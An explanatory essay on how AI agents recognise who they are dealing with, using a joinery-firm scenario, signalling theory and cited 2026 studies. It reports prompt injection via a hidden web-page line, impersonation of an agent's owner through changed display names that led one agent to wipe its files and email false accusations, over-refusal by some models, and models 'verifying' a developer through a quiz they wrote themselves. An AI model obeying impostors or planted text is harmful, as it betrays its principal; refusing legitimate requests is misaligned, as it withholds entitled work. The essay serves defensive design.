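# How an AI agent can tell what kind of counterparty it is dealing with

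## The decision an agent has to make and the evidence it can use

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act on someone's behalf, for example by answering mail, booking appointments, paying bills or changing files. Its counterparty is whoever or whatever is on the other side of an exchange. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across company boundaries, defines an agent's principal as the human or organisation on whose authority it acts and to whom others ultimately attribute its actions. Recognising the counterparty matters because of this attribution. If a stranger persuades a firm's agent to send out a customer list, others will attribute the disclosure to the firm.

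A human secretary can usually tell who she is dealing with without having to think about it, because she knows the boss's voice, the supplier's habits and what a circular looks like. A language model mostly has only text to go on, and a sentence typed by the principal is identical to the same sentence copied from a web page. The model needs a mark from outside the text to tell them apart. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model that receives messages, checks them and passes them on, has to supply that mark.

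### One morning in a small firm

Suppose an agent works for a joinery firm with six employees. The owner has given it access to her mailbox, the team chat, the phone line and a public web endpoint, an internet address where other companies' software can send requests. Between eight and noon, five things reach it. In the team chat, the owner asks it to move Thursday's fitting to Friday and tell the customer. The timber supplier emails an invoice for £4,800 and mentions a new bank account. A man rings from a number that isn't in the firm's records, says he is standing in for the firm's accountant and asks for last quarter's payroll file. A hotel group's software requests a price for forty doors through the endpoint. While looking up the dimensions of a hinge, the agent opens a web page with a buried line that tells AI assistants to forward their user's recent mail to a certain address.

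The morning is easy when described this way because the description already identifies most of the counterparties. The agent gets only a chat message from some account, an email with some address in its From line, a voice, a web request and a page of text.

The agent chooses among five kinds of counterparty. The owner is the principal. The supplier is a known contact, meaning a party other than the principal that the agent or its principal has dealt with before. The caller is a stranger, because the firm has no record of dealing with him before. The hotel group's software is a bot, the term for any counterparty that is software. The web page is anonymous content, which is text the agent comes across with no identifiable party addressing the agent.

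These five mix the answers to four questions, so they don't form a single scale. An agent that asks only one of the questions will get the others wrong.

| What arrived | Is anyone addressing the agent? | Same party as before? | Who is it? | Human or software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Yes | Yes, if the login is sound | The owner | Probably human |
| Invoice mail | Yes | Apparently | The supplier, if the address is genuine | Could be a clerk or an invoicing program |
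| Phone call | Yes | No record | Unknown | Probably human, possibly a synthetic voice |
| Request for a price | Yes | No record | The hotel group, if its credentials hold up | Software |
| Web page | No | Does not arise | Unknown author | Makes no difference |

An agent can know that it is dealing with the same party as before without knowing who that party is. If the hotel software signs each request with the same cryptographic key for a year, the agent can be confident that it has dealt with one party throughout and still have no idea who runs the software. The agent can also be certain of a company's name the first time the company contacts it.

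A single message can also contain some text addressed to the agent and some that isn't. When the owner forwards a customer's complaint, she is addressing the agent only in the covering line, and the customer wrote the rest. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) includes this kind of confusion in its tests, where an assistant fails if it treats a relative's letter as if the user had written it.

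The bot fits awkwardly among the five kinds of counterparty because software always acts for somebody, and knowing that a counterparty is a bot doesn't tell the agent whom it acts for. The hotel group's program acts for a stranger, the supplier's invoicing program for a known contact, and a calendar tool that posts reminders into the team chat for the owner herself. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish four kinds of non-human identity: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the delegated identity. Delegated identity is what a human or organisation has authorised the software to do for them. It is conveyed by a verifiable grant, such as an access token that can be traced to the person who gave permission, and any of the other three can hold such a grant.

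A credential also does not reliably show that the counterparty is software. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities. The rest run them on shared keys (45.6%) or on credentials inherited from a human. When an agent logs in with the password of a supplier's clerk, the login looks the same as the clerk's.

### Claims, evidence and permission

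All the arrivals except the web page come with a claim about who is behind them. Evidence is something that would be less likely to turn up if the claim were false. The caller's "I'm standing in for your accountant" is a claim, and he would say it whether or not it was true. If he also knows the accountant's name, that is evidence, but it is very weak if the name is on the firm's website. If the agent hangs up, calls the accountant's office on the number it already has and reaches the same man, that is much stronger evidence.

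Fluent conversation makes it harder to tell counterparties apart, and language models can be misled by it. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) found that some models rejected an unsupported claim of identity but accepted it after the claimant passed a quiz the model had made up.

Authentication is the check that a party controls something tied to an identity, such as an account or a key. Authorisation is the decision about what that party may do. *Authenticated vs verified vs authorized* (2026), a post by Fingerprint, a company that sells bot detection, adds a step between them called verification. In this scheme, a valid signature from the hotel group's software would authenticate it, which means only that the sender holds the key. Verification confirms that the key belongs to the hotel group. Whether the hotel group may see the firm's trade prices is a question of authorisation,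 which the owner has to decide because cryptography can't settle it.

Authenticating a counterparty may make an agent's later decision worse. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested several ways to limit how much displayed identities influence an agent. Hiding the identity cues improved results in 20 of 24 combinations of agent software and vulnerability measure. Keeping the cues and proving them genuine increased what the paper calls terminal harm for every piece of agent software compared, which the paper attributes to proof making the cues more credible. These results come from one model, Minimax-M3, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

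There is a further gap for software. Otsuka and colleagues write that the certificates that identify a running process authenticate "the container and not the content". The hotel group's program can be the right program and still pass on a bad instruction that someone slipped into its input.

### Where the judgement happens

Either the runtime or the language model can recognise what kind of counterparty the agent is dealing with, and they have different strengths. The runtime can use facts that are not in a message's text, such as which account holds the chat session, whether an email passed the checks for its domain, and whether a signature matches a key. It applies fixed rules, so the wording of a message cannot change the result. But a rule about mail domains does not take into account that the supplier has kept the same bank for nine years, or that a stand-in accountant has no obvious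 need for the payroll file. The model can take such facts into account, but it is vulnerable because the counterparty wrote much of its input and chose the words for their effect.

Abbas and Xu hold that identity has to come from a security component outside the model, and that dialogue must never create or change it. This seems right for establishing who someone is. But odd content is still a good reason for the model to doubt an identity that the runtime has confirmed. The model should therefore be able to lower a counterparty's standing but never raise it.

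This works only if the runtime's finding reaches the model, and sometimes it doesn't. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) describes a label placed before each message from another agent. The label has a field for the sender and instructions for the model to treat the message as untrusted input, not to follow embedded instructions or disclose secrets, and to reply as it would to a colleague. Of the three agent frontends in the paper, only Hermes fills in the sender's real identity. OpenClaw always writes "user" and Claude Code always writes "remote-agent", because their gateways do not pass the identity on to the container where the agent runs. In either set-up, the model could not tell the hotel group's software from any other sender, even if the gateway had checked its identity carefully. "User" could also mislead the model, since in most chat software it means the person the assistant serves.

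### Two ways to be wrong

False acceptance is mistaking a party for someone closer to the principal, or more trusted, than it is. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that used email and the chat service Discord. In one case, an agent in a new channel mistook an impostor for its owner because the impostor had changed their display name. Shapira and colleagues suggest relying on each account's fixed user ID, which they call a partial remedy. This check is a job for the runtime. The same mistake would happen in the joinery firm if an apprentice changed his name to the owner's in the team chat and the agent did as he asked.

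False rejection is mistaking a party for one that is more distant or less trusted. Suppose the timber supplier moves its billing to an outside service, and a genuine invoice arrives from an address the firm has never seen. The agent files it as junk, the bill goes unpaid, and three weeks later the firm has no oak.

An agent can avoid all false acceptances by refusing everybody, so a test that counts only false acceptances rewards a useless agent. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* pairs each trap in its trust tests with a case that differs in one detail and in which the assistant should act. An assistant that holds back in that case also fails. False acceptances and false refusals seldom do equal harm, so the evidence an agent should ask for depends on the request as well as the requester.

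Both errors vary in severity. Mistaking the caller for the accountant's stand-in is bad, and mistaking him for the owner is worse. Obeying the line in the hinge page is also a serious false acceptance, because the agent treats text that nobody addressed to it as an instruction from its principal.

### What a signal would cost an impostor

For the agent, a signal is anything observable that makes one kind of counterparty more likely than another. Some signals deserve much more weight than others, and the most useful account of why comes from the game theorist Michael Bacharach and the sociologist Diego Gambetta. Cook summarises their account as two problems in *Trust in Society*, the 2001 volume that contains their chapter. The primary problem of trust is whether a given person can be relied on to do a given thing. The secondary problem is whether the signs of trustworthiness can themselves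 be trusted. The joinery owner solved the primary problem with her timber supplier years ago. Her agent faces the secondary problem on the morning of the invoice, because the mail has the supplier's name on it but a forgery would too.

Their answer draws on signalling theory, which studies what keeps signals honest when some senders would gain by lying. *Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011) describes a reliable signal as one that is worth producing truthfully but too difficult or expensive to produce falsely. Lifting a 200-pound weight is a reliable signal of strength. A wedding ring is a less reliable signal of marriage, because anyone can buy one.

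Written out, there are two conditions. Let *B* be what a party gains from being taken for genuine and *C* what it costs that party to produce the signal. The signal separates the genuine party from the impostor when

*B*(genuine) > *C*(genuine) and *B*(impostor) < *C*(impostor).

Each condition guards against one of the two errors. If the first fails, honest parties will not bother with the signal, and an agent that requires it will reject them. For example, a six-person timber yard will not set up cryptographic signing to sell oak to a joiner. If the second fails, impostors will produce the signal too, and an agent that relies on it will accept them.

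A good signal need not be a burden to honest senders. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) constructs games in which signals stay honest without burdening the sender, even though the interests of the two sides conflict. The burden that matters is the one a liar would face, so the owner's login is no weaker as evidence for taking her only four seconds.

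The second condition also includes the impostor's gain, which depends on what he asks for. Suppose it costs a criminal £300 to break into the supplier's mailbox. An email from that mailbox is then ample evidence for a changed delivery time, since a criminal would have little reason to spend £300 to make a joiner wait for a delivery. It is far too weak to justify paying a £4,800 invoice into a new bank account. Forgeries sent in bulk are weaker evidence still, because one that costs £300 to prepare and goes to a thousand firms costs only 30p per firm.

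The morning's signals rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to fake. The order is a judgement based on how each mechanism works, and nobody has measured how hard they are to fake on a single scale.

| Signal | What an impostor has to do |
|---|---|
| The caller's introduction, a display name in the chat, the instruction in the web page | Say it or type it |
| The phone number on the display, the address in the From line | Set the field to the desired value, if no check stands behind it |
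| Knowledge of the firm's jobs, prices and accountant | Read the website, or get hold of old mail |
| Mail that passes the checks for the supplier's domain | Take over a mailbox or a server at the supplier |
| A message from the owner's logged-in chat session | Steal her login and any second factor, or pick up her unlocked phone |
| A request signed with a key that the firm can tie to the hotel group | Steal the private key |

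The order of neighbouring rows can change. If the owner's chat password is her dog's name, her chat account belongs several rows further up. The final clause of the last row is essential because anyone can generate a new key for free and sign with it. A signature from an unfamiliar key is therefore almost no evidence of who is asking, but if the same key signs a message next month, that will be strong evidence that the same party is back.

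*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* sorts trust by where it comes from: direct knowledge of the counterparty, a third party who vouches for it, or inference from its behaviour over time. It flags only the last as manipulable. The cost principle suggests this is because behaving well for a few weeks takes little effort, and almost none for a program.

Behaviour is useful evidence partly because much of it is not meant to influence the agent. Donath calls any feature that reveals something about a person a "cue", and reserves "signal" for those produced in order to communicate. Typing rhythm, for example, is a cue that nobody fakes until word gets round that a system uses it to spot bots. Bot writers then have a reason to imitate it, and it is only as reliable as it is hard to imitate.

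How often impostors try to pass as someone else depends on how much effort their targets put into detection, and vice versa. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game and finds that moderately accurate detection can keep mimicry rare even where the stakes are very high. It also finds that the equilibrium rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. These results would help a bank that fraudsters study closely. They help the joinery firm less, because whoever mails forged invoices to ten thousand small businesses has probably never looked at how this one checks them.

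## Recognising the principal through an authenticated channel

Unlike everyone else who contacts the agent, the owner of the joinery firm set it up, so she could enter her accounts on the machine before the first message arrived. To recognise her later, the runtime only has to check incoming messages against that record.

### From the login to the label

Before sending her message about Thursday's fitting, she logged in to the team chat with a password and perhaps a second factor, such as a code from her phone. The chat platform then gave her app a session token, a long random string that the app sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to log in each time. The platform had also given her account a number when she opened it, and that number stays the same for as long as the account exists. When she presses send, the platform looks up which account the token belongs to and attaches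 that account's number to the message. Neither she nor anyone else in the chat can set the number on a message.

The runtime receives the text with the number attached and looks the number up in the record from set-up day. If it finds the owner's entry, it passes the text to the model with a label that gives the result. Under Anthropic's *Channels reference*, a guide to connecting outside message sources to the coding agent Claude Code, the connecting software should likewise check the sender first and drop messages from anyone not on its list before they reach the model. The remaining messages reach the model inside a tag that names the source. Claude Code fills in the source from its own configuration, so the sender cannot set it.

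Device pairing also lets an agent recognise its principal when no chat platform connects them. OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes the procedure for this open-source personal assistant, which people run on their own machines. The owner creates a setup code in a session that already has administrator rights, then scans the code with her phone. The code contains a single-use token that expires after ten minutes and the address of her gateway, the part of the runtime that all messages pass through. The gateway uses the code to admit the phone, records it as an approved device and issues it a token for later connections.

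Either way, passing the check proves only that someone holding a live token for the owner's account or device sent the message. To conclude that the owner wrote it, the agent has to assume that she entered the right account at the start and that nobody else has gained access to it since.

### Why the number is evidence and the name is not

A message carries both a display name and an account number, and only the account number is hard to fake. An impostor can change his display name in seconds, but he needs the owner's token or password to send a message under her account number.

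Software has repeatedly confused an account's name with the account itself. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 compared Discord senders with the list of permitted accounts by display name. Anyone with a Discord account could use the agent by changing their display name to match one on the list. The entry rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* records the same mistake for Slack. On Telegram the problem was the username, which an advisory listed by GitLab calls "mutable/recyclable". If someone gives up a username, a stranger can take it, so a name that was correct when the owner added it to the list may later admit a different person.

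An identifier is also unique only within the system that issued it. On Matrix, a chat network in which many organisations run their own servers, a full address consists of a user name and a server. OSV's *CVE-2026-28471* (2026) describes OpenClaw versions that matched the user name without checking the server, so an attacker could pass as the owner by registering the same user name on his own server. OpenClaw's owner list avoids this kind of collision by storing the platform with the number.

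The number must also be the sender's. OSV's *GHSA-2ch6-x3g4-7759* describes a case where an operator could add a conversation to a list and thereby let everyone in it run commands. OpenClaw fixed this by matching only the sender. Anthropic also warns developers that group chats have separate identifiers for the room and the sender, and that checking the room's identifier lets in any member.

People keep going back to matching by name because names are readable and a list of eighteen-digit numbers is hard to proofread. OpenClaw still offers settings that restore name matching on eight chat platforms, and each setting has "dangerously" in its name.

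### How one assistant decides who is writing

OpenClaw's security documentation tells operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where the agent may act, and only then to consider the model, which they should assume an attacker can manipulate.

When a private message arrives from an account that isn't on record, the gateway by default withholds it from the model and sends the account an eight-character code. The code expires after an hour, and no more than three requests can be pending at a time on one channel account, which keeps a stranger from flooding the owner with requests. The owner can approve the request in a control panel that shows the sender's ID or by typing the code at the command line. The gateway then adds the sender's account to a stored list of accounts that may write to the agent privately, but the approval doesn't extend to group chats.

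Accounts on a separate owner list can update the software, restart the gateway, change the configuration and approve commands. The set-up wizard asks for the owner's user ID and has her confirm it. But if nobody is on the owner list yet, approving an account's request at the command line also makes that account the owner. If the joinery owner skips the wizard and approves her apprentice at the command line to try the system out, the apprentice's account becomes the agent's owner. In the control panel, she would have to tick a box to make that account the owner.

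When an owner pairs her own chat account, she reads the pairing code in the chat app and enters it on the machine, which shows that one person controls both. If she instead approves a code that arrived in a text saying "it's me, new account", she has no evidence of who sent it beyond the text itself. Anthropic uses pairing codes for Telegram and Discord messages to Claude Code. For iMessage, the software instead reads the user's own addresses from the Messages database on her computer and lets messages from those addresses through without a code.

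Some assistants also look senders up in the owner's contact book. Mari, a commercial assistant, checks every sender against the owner's account on that channel, a link to that account, a cache of recent sessions and the contacts table, in the order given on its product page. A sender who matches none of them counts as unknown. Mari assigns each sender one of six levels, each with its own limit. The owner has no limit, people it has spoken to before have a limit of fifty messages an hour, people who are only in the address book have twenty, and strangers have five. Blocked senders get no reply. Because Mari defaults to "unknown", a gap in the records leads to a false rejection, which the owner can correct. No level is specific to software, so a bot would get the same level as its account.

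### An impostor who changed channels

Shapira and colleagues saw an agent catch someone impersonating its owner under a changed display name, then later fall for the same trick by the same person. The agent, Ash, ran on OpenClaw with the Kimi K2.5 model, and its owner was a researcher named Chris. Another researcher, who had no authority over Ash, kept asking it for sensitive information about other people. Ash called the requests suspicious, refused to keep cooperating with that account and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the Discord user ID had not changed, and refused.

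Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash judged ownership mostly from the name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check. When the impostor asked, Ash began preparing to shut its system down. It also followed instructions to change its name and wipe its persistent files, which held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of interactions with people. The impostor also reassigned administrative access by adding new instructions to the ones Ash worked from.

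Neither the conversation history nor Ash's suspicion of the account carried over to the new channel. The account's Discord user ID was the same in both channels, but Ash had nothing in the new one to compare it with. OpenClaw's system prompt named the owner, but as Shapira and colleagues point out, the model could not verify that declaration. The refusal in the first channel had therefore depended on a comparison within one conversation, and there was no lasting record for repeating it. The owner's fixed user ID would have supplied that record, most safely in an owner list that the runtime checks before the model sees anything.

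Impersonating Ash's owner, Chris, gave a person great influence over Ash because it gave his word so much weight. In another of the study's cases, Ash had spent more than an hour telling an aggrieved researcher that it would leave the server. When the real Chris told it to stay, it agreed at once. After the two-week trial ended, one of the researchers used the renaming trick again and told Ash, as Chris, that a certain man was a danger to him and others. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because of an unrelated suspension.

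These are single incidents, and the researchers were looking for weaknesses. They show that the route could be exploited on that set-up in February 2026, but not how often other agents would be fooled.

### What the label does for the model

A correct lookup helps only if the model acts on the result. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) measured the effect of stating in each message who the model is talking to.

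Li and Shi's benchmark puts an agent between its principal, who briefs it, and a counterparty whose interests may differ, played by another language model. In one item, the principal is selling a used car for $15,000 and would accept $12,000, but doesn't want the buyer to know. Other items contain nothing confidential. In one, a coworker asks for a sourdough recipe that the principal is happy to share, and the agent fails only if it refuses. Li and Shi ran thirteen models on 36 core items under three conditions. In the plain condition, the model got the briefing with no advice about loyalty. In the second, it also got seven rules telling it to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger whose claims it could not check. The third added a tag to every message that marked the reader as the principal or a third party.

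As a side effect, the rules sometimes led models to mistake the principal for the adversary, for example by refusing to draft her own self-review because her briefing had marked the contents as private. On twelve items that test for this mistake, models refused in nine runs with the rules alone and in three with the tag added. If the tag did nothing, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 25 (Fisher's exact test, treating the two sets of runs as independent). A real effect is therefore likely, but twelve items are too few to estimate its size. The improvement also held on fresh items and in runs where the counterparty tried to fake a principal's tag.

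The tag had less effect across the whole benchmark. Li and Shi count a run as harmful if the agent fails the principal in any way, including by refusing a legitimate request. Adding the tag to the rules lowered the harm rate for seven of the thirteen models, raised it for four and left two unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from 17% to zero, while Mistral Large went from 6% to 22%. GPT-5 stayed at 71%, and nearly all of its failures came from refusing too much. Each figure comes from testing the items only once, and Li and Shi warn that such values are noisy.

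Two features of the design limit what one can conclude about labels in general. First, the principal's version of the tag also explains that "private" refers to third parties and instructs the model to produce the requested document in full, and some of the gain may come from that instruction. Second, the test software always identified the reader correctly, so the tag was always true. A label makes the model follow the runtime's findings more closely, even when they are wrong. If a thief deceived the runtime, the runtime would attach the same tag to the thief's messages, and the model would be instructed to produce whatever document the thief requested in full.

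Labelling each message with its sender matters because a single conversation can contain several people. By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages into one shared conversation, and its documentation warns that one user could see what another wrote. An agent that treated the whole conversation as the owner's would wrongly attribute other people's messages to them. The labels also have to be saved with the conversation, because an agent that stores it in memory without them will later give the owner's and the apprentice's words equal weight.

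### One person, several accounts

The joinery owner uses the team chat at her desk, WhatsApp on site and email in the evening. Each platform numbers its accounts separately, so recognising her account in the chat doesn't enable an agent to recognise her on WhatsApp.

The safe way to link a principal's two accounts is to add the second from within the first. She says in the logged-in team chat that she is adding a phone number, the agent sends a code to that number, and she types the code back into the chat. The agent can trust the new account because she added it from a session the runtime had already verified. The agent should never link an account just because someone writing from it claims to be her, although some models do accept such claims.

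OpenClaw has two separate ways to link a person's accounts. An operator can list the person's Discord, Telegram and WhatsApp identifiers as a named group, then use that group wherever a list of permitted senders is needed. The *identityLinks* setting instead merges the person's private conversations across channels, so that the agent has a single history with them. Neither makes an account an owner, because ownership has its own list. A conversation's identifier only decides where a message goes and gives nobody permission to do anything. The word "session" can mean either a login or a conversation, so the two are easy to confuse. The impostor in the private channel had a valid conversation with Ash but no claim to its owner's authority.

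Linking has a price. Suppose that in a given year a thief has a 1% chance of getting into her team chat, 1% for her mailbox and 3% for her phone number. If all three count as the owner and the break-ins are independent, the chance that somebody can pose as her is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 4.9%,

or nearly five times the risk of the team chat alone. The figures are invented, but adding an account can only raise the total. A firm can keep most of the convenience by letting every linked account ask about the diary and accepting payment orders only from the strongest one. Merging the histories still leaks something, since a thief on the weak account can ask what she discussed on the strong one.

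An agent should also remember across channels that an account is suspicious, and links of this kind don't record that. Ash correctly identified a hostile account, then treated it as new in the next channel. Within one platform, the runtime can easily prevent this by keeping a note against the account number and applying it wherever that number appears. The note stops working once the hostile party opens an account on another platform.

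### Where the check goes wrong

If a thief copies the owner's token, every step of the lookup still succeeds. The platform attaches the owner's number, the runtime finds the matching entry, and the model receives the thief's message labelled as the owner's. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes how this might happen without any attack on the chat platform. OpenClaw stored login tokens and pairing credentials in unencrypted files, so anyone who could read the disk could take over accounts on every connected channel. The owner can replace a stolen gateway token, and OpenClaw's checklist for doing so ends with a check that the old one no longer works, but she first has to find out about the theft.

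An agent can't confirm who controls an account by asking that account. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner Andy and saying that an impostor had seized Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly refused. They then checked their decision by asking the Discord account whether it was still Andy, and took its yes as conclusive, although a hijacker would also have said yes. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as confirmation, even though both relied on that one account. Approval prompts that an agent sends to its owner's phone have the same weakness. Anthropic warns that anyone who can reply through the connected channel can approve the agent's actions, so someone who steals the owner's chat account can approve them too. A second check needs to use a channel that the thief probably doesn't control, such as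 a call to the owner's own number when the suspect message came by chat.

An apprentice may pick up a workshop tablet on which the owner has already logged in. Some systems go further than a login and treat the device itself as evidence of identity. *Identity Verification* describes one such system, made by Knock Knock, a company whose AI agents talk to visitors on business websites. The system verifies a visitor at once if it has verified that person on the same browser or device before, even under its policy for healthcare and finance. If it had verified the owner on the tablet and the apprentice then typed in his own email address, it would reject his claim, keep the owner's identity and log a conflict. It would have falsely accepted him as the owner and falsely rejected his real identity. Knock Knock deals with customers rather than principals, but an agent that recognised its owner by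 her device would make both mistakes too.

**The principal on a new phone.** Suppose the owner replaces her phone and writes from the new one over the mobile network. When no direct proof is available, Knock Knock adds up points: 60 for a matching device fingerprint, 20 for an internet address seen within the last month, and 15 each for an email address and a phone number already on file. Her email address and phone number give her 30 points. The moderate policy requires 60 and the strict one 80, so the system treats her identity as claimed but not verified.

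A chat login would have avoided this, because the account number is the same on any phone. With device pairing, OpenClaw treats the new phone as a new device, and she must approve it from a session that already has administrator rights or at the gateway machine. If the lost phone was her only other way in, she has to go to the office. Credentials stored on a device are harder to steal remotely but easier to lose.

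An agent's caution can permanently lock out an owner who has lost her paired device. When the researcher posing as Andy offered a photograph and answers to personal questions, Doug refused, writing, "You're offering authentication methods you control." The reasoning is sound, but it would also have shut out the real Andy. It is better to settle this during set-up, when the owner can pair a second device or name a person whose word the agent should take if she loses the first.

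OpenClaw can wake an agent at a fixed hour, and by default it also wakes the agent every thirty minutes to work through a checklist in a file. No principal logs in at these times, so the runtime has no session to look up. It can only check who created the job, and only if it recorded this at the time. If the owner created it, the label should show that she ordered the job and on what date, because "owner" alone suggests that she is there to answer questions.

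A schedule can also prolong the effects of briefly mistaking an impostor for the owner. Scheduled jobs keep running after the chat that created them ends, and OpenClaw advises operators to withhold the scheduling tool from any agent that handles untrusted content. The checklist carries a similar risk because the agent can edit it. An impostor who gets an agent to rewrite its files, as happened to Ash, could add an instruction there that runs every half hour long after the owner has recovered her account.

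Refusing all scheduled work because no principal is present would also be a mistake. The owner's authority still applies, but only to what she ordered. If she set up a monthly payment to her timber supplier in March, the agent can make it in October while she is asleep. It should not send the money to a new bank account given in an email that morning, because she knew nothing about that account when she gave the order.

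## Judging identity from what someone says, writes or sounds like

Suppose the joinery owner breaks her phone, borrows a customer's, and rings the firm's number to ask the agent to pay the timber supplier today. The call has no login and comes from the customer's number. The agent can judge her identity only from her claim to be the owner, her answers to its questions, and the sound of her voice. If she texted, it would have her writing style instead of her voice. An impostor can attempt all of these, so their value as evidence depends on how much harder they are for him than for her.

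### A bare claim

An impostor says "It's me" as readily as the owner does, so the claim's likelihood ratio is close to one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a signal appears with one kind of counterparty than with another.

Language models handle this case well when the claim is made on its own. Abbas and Xu, of Purdue University, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 by claiming to be one of each model's developers. All five rejected the claim. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral gave much the same reason, that they had no employee records, credentials or identity service to check it against.

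An agent should give more weight to a claim that lowers the speaker's standing than to one that raises it. If someone using the owner's logged-in tablet types that he is only the apprentice, the agent should believe him, since hardly anyone who could pass as the owner would gain by posing as the apprentice. The agent can also use a claimed identity to choose which number on file to call back, though calling the owner's number won't help if her phone isn't working.

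### A test the model writes and marks itself

An agent that can't verify a claim may try to question the claimant. Abbas and Xu next asked each assistant to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. They prepared answers outside the model under test, from published information about the model family and detailed engineering explanations. They then gave the assistant these answers and asked for a verdict of Verified, Not Verified or Cannot Verify. They never gave any model a credential.

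Claude refused to write the test because it had no authoritative source to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote questions and assessed the answers, but concluded that they could show only what the user knew, and returned Cannot Verify. Qwen asked about topics such as data curation and training failures, and judged that the answers went beyond public knowledge. It returned Verified and welcomed the user back to the team. Mistral's requests included an undisclosed dataset and private deployment details, and it also returned Verified. Llama reached the same verdict in its own words, calling the user "not only my original developer" but someone familiar with its inner workings. It then proposed that they work together to protect its future.

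The procedure is circular because the same model chose the questions, decided what a good answer would contain, marked the answers and announced who the user was. A real check compares an answer with a record fixed beforehand that the claimant can't influence. Here, only text was added to the conversation between the model's first refusal and its verdict.

Harder questions would not have helped. If a model can answer a question about its own development, it probably learned the answer from material that other people can read too. If it can't, as with Mistral's undisclosed dataset, it can only judge whether the reply sounds right, and a competent engineer can invent one that does. Even if the model marked every reply correctly, the results would show only that the user had access to the right information, whether from public documents, a leak, a colleague or another language model.

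The false verdict did not visibly make the models more permissive. Abbas and Xu asked Qwen and Mistral whether the user's new status changed their safety rules, tool permissions or what they would disclose, and both said no. Llama began claiming to see its own hidden settings, some of which did not fit the Windows computer it was running on, but it still refused to give out server names, internal addresses and keys.

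This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the evidence for Qwen and Mistral is the models' own account of how they would behave, and Abbas and Xu did not observe any model acting on its verdict through tools. An agent with a mailbox and a memory has more ways to go wrong. For example, it might summarise the call from the pond and save "caller verified as owner", which a later session may read as an established fact. Abbas and Xu recommend recording, for every role, who vouched for it, how strongly and until when, in fields that generated text can't fill in.

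The study is also very small. It reports one staged sequence per model and doesn't say how many times each was repeated, so three acceptances out of five are not an error rate, and another run might go differently. Each model marked answers to its own questions, and Llama went through a longer sequence than the others. The study does show that a current model can correctly refuse a claim and then persuade itself to accept it a few turns later.

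### Questions with an answer on file

The joinery agent has an advantage over those chatbots because it holds the firm's records. If it asks the caller what the firm quoted for the staircase in Mill Lane, nothing she says can change the right answer. This removes the circularity, but other people may also know the answer.

Suppose the owner remembers the quote 80% of the time, and an impostor who has read only the firm's website guesses it 5% of the time. She is 16 times as likely as he is to answer correctly, so a right answer is useful evidence that the person is the owner. Now suppose the impostor has broken into her mailbox and can look up the quote. He answers correctly 98% of the time, and the ratio falls to 80/98, or about 0.8. A right answer is now slight evidence that the person is the impostor, because the owner sometimes forgets. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds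 for any question whose answer is in a file. Such a question can stop casual fraudsters, but a thief who has read the mail, the bookkeeper or a former employee can answer it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to accept security questions, such as the name of one's school, as a way of logging in. According to NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, it withdrew them mainly because they often rely on information that is "private but not secret". People also give the same answers on many sites, so one leak exposes them everywhere. They may also misremember the form of an answer, entering "Central High School" instead of "Central High". To accept both, a system often has to store the answer in readable form, which a thief can read too. It can store a password in a scrambled form that only an exact match will reproduce.

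A language model makes that last problem worse in one way. It is good at recognizing that the two school names match, but it needs the answer in its input to do so, and a persuasive caller may get it to reveal that answer. The questions can also give away information. A stranger who is asked about the staircase in Mill Lane learns that the firm has a customer there. He can hang up, call back and use what he learned, unless the runtime counts failed attempts against the identity he claimed.

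### Writing style

Tone helped mislead Ash, the agent that mistook an impostor for its owner in a new private channel. Software can compare writing styles much more carefully. Authorship verification means deciding whether a particular person wrote a text. One common kind of program is trained on texts by many writers to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts by the same person. It then measures the distance between the new text's list and the lists for samples of the person's writing, and counts a distance below a set threshold as a match.

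Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, compared Amazon reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people to find a good threshold for judging whether two texts have the same author. With the best of the six programs they tried, a version of LUAR, the average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.26 separated the two groups best, but they overlap. If both are roughly bell-shaped with the same spread, the published figures imply that about 11% of each falls on the wrong side.

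That result is for 700 words on each side. The owner's request to move Thursday's fitting has perhaps a dozen words, far too few for a test of this kind.

Colleagues' writing is harder to tell apart than strangers' writing. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) tested six authorship verification methods on emails by 76 employees of the energy company Enron, and on text messages and tweets by other people. On the emails, one of the methods, LUAR, rejected a language model's imitations 69% more often, in relative terms, than it rejected emails by other real employees. No rejection rate can exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of the real employees' emails and wrongly accepted at least 41%. The joinery firm should worry about this too, since a bookkeeper writing as she normally does about the firm's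 routine business could pass for the owner.

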